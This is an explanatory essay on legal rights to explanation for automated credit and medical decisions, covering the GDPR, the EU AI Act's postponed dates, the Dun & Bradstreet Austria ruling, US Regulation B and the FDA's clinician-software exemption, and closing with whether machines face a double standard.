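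Respect is harder to define. Reuben Binns and others, cited by Smart and colleagues, found that people apply much the same ideas of justice to algorithmic decisions as to human ones, and that explanations only sometimes help them judge whether a decision was fair. A hearing with someone who listens and replies can show an applicant that her views were considered, which a good accuracy figure can't do. Giving her a reason can also show respect, but the reason has to be true, because a bank that comforts her with a plausible reason its model didn't use is treating her as someone to be managed.

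### What the law requires

The main EU rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the AI Act, which sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk", including credit scoring and many medical devices. In the US, Regulation B covers refusals of credit, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices.

| Rule | Who must explain what to whom | Could an accurate opaque system comply? |
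|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that controls the data tells the person how it used her data to reach an automated decision | Yes, if the account is true and she can understand it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation provides a human who will hear her challenge | Yes, where the law allows an automated decision at all |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer tells the organisation using the system how accurate it is, what its limits are and how to interpret its outputs | Probably |
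| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer builds the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and overrule it | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system tells the affected person what part it played and the main elements of the decision | Yes, but with difficulty if the output settled the matter |
| Regulation B | The lender tells the applicant the specific main reasons for refusing credit | Only if the lender can identify them |
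| FDA test for exempt software | The developer lets a clinician review the basis for a recommendation | Usually not, but the FDA can authorise it as a medical device |

None of these rules excuses an organisation from explaining because its system is accurate.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Automated decisions that use health data face tighter limits, so a hospital would find it harder than a bank to let a system decide alone.

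An organisation can't avoid the article just by splitting the work with another company. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the company said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

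The Court held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

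A company with an opaque model can therefore comply by rerunning the model with changes to the woman's data and reporting what happens. A fluent explanation that misreports what the model did would not describe the principles actually applied. But the ruling doesn't specify which changes the company has to report, so the company might still pick the ones least useful for challenging the decision, as Huang and Grote fear. She has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, which would be more useful to someone like Aisha.

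These articles still apply unchanged, although the EU is working on amendments to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. An earlier proposal would have weakened Article 22, but the campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the Council's first compromise had dropped that change.

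### The AI Act's moving dates

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that these products include medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

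Article 13 will require a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. That doesn't seem to require anyone to trace how the system reached each answer. A hospital could interpret a cancer score of 8 if the developer told it how many patients with that score had cancer and which patients the tests had left out. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can spot faults, resist automation bias and decide not to follow an output. Lawyers may disagree about how well those people must understand the system to do this.

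Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this right also covers decisions that a human makes using the system's output. It could therefore help an applicant whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But it applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whose scan goes through an AI medical device would generally have no claim under it.

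Article 86 may already apply, because *Article 113, EU AI Act*, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and the postponement doesn't mention Article 86. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. It would be unwise to rely on that argument, since the GDPR may require an explanation anyway.

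### Credit refusals and medical software in the US

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, such as the age of a car, even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can simply list "length of residence", which tells her roughly what to check but not how much longer she would have to stay at her address.

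A lender with an opaque model has to work out which factors mattered most, and popular explanation tools can point to features the model didn't use. If the lender can't find the real reasons, it can't lawfully use the model to refuse people, however accurate it is. A readable model makes those reasons much easier to find.

The FDA's test comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. An AI model that recommends exploratory surgery without an explanation would not meet this condition. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so a tumour-detection system would be a medical device even if its results came with full explanations.

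A developer whose system fails the test can still ask the FDA to authorise it as a device, with evidence that it is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, a clinician who can't check the system's recommendation can at least rely on the regulator's assessment. Neither route gives the patient a right to an explanation. US agencies revise their rules and guidance, so lenders and developers should check the current wording.

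### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) describes Zerilli and colleagues' argument that people may demand better explanations from machines than humans can always give. The experiments on choice blindness support this, since people confidently justified choices they had never made. A loan officer might similarly refuse an applicant because of her accent but sincerely believe the reason was her low savings. Huang and Grote describe a related complaint that a right to explanation requires more transparency than service industries, governments or even good science usually provide.

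Holding machines to a higher standard can also cause the kind of harm London warned about in medicine. If a bank replaces an accurate model with loan officers who give fluent reasons but make more mistakes, more people will get the wrong decision.

A loan officer, however, can hear about something nobody planned for, such as a hospital stay that explains three missed payments, and the bank can discipline her. A fault in a widely used score can also harm an applicant at one bank after another. But testers can find such a fault more easily than the scattered faults of 500 loan officers, and one correction fixes it everywhere.

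Some critics of a right to explanation prefer independent certification of AI systems or assessments of their effects on society. Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives give the affected person no role. Certification could reduce the number of mistakes like the one in Aisha's case, but she would still need a way to get hers corrected.

Smart and colleagues take their demand for contestability and accountability from the rules that already govern human decisions in law, medicine and banking, so it isn't itself a double standard. Under Regulation B, too, a lender owes a rejected applicant its reasons whether a model or a loan officer turned her down. Article 22 of the GDPR does treat machines differently, because it gives a right to human intervention to someone refused by a model but not to someone refused by a careless clerk. Lawmakers may have assumed that the clerk would listen.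 If he doesn't, the applicant needs an appeal just as much, and a bank can offer the same appeal in both cases.
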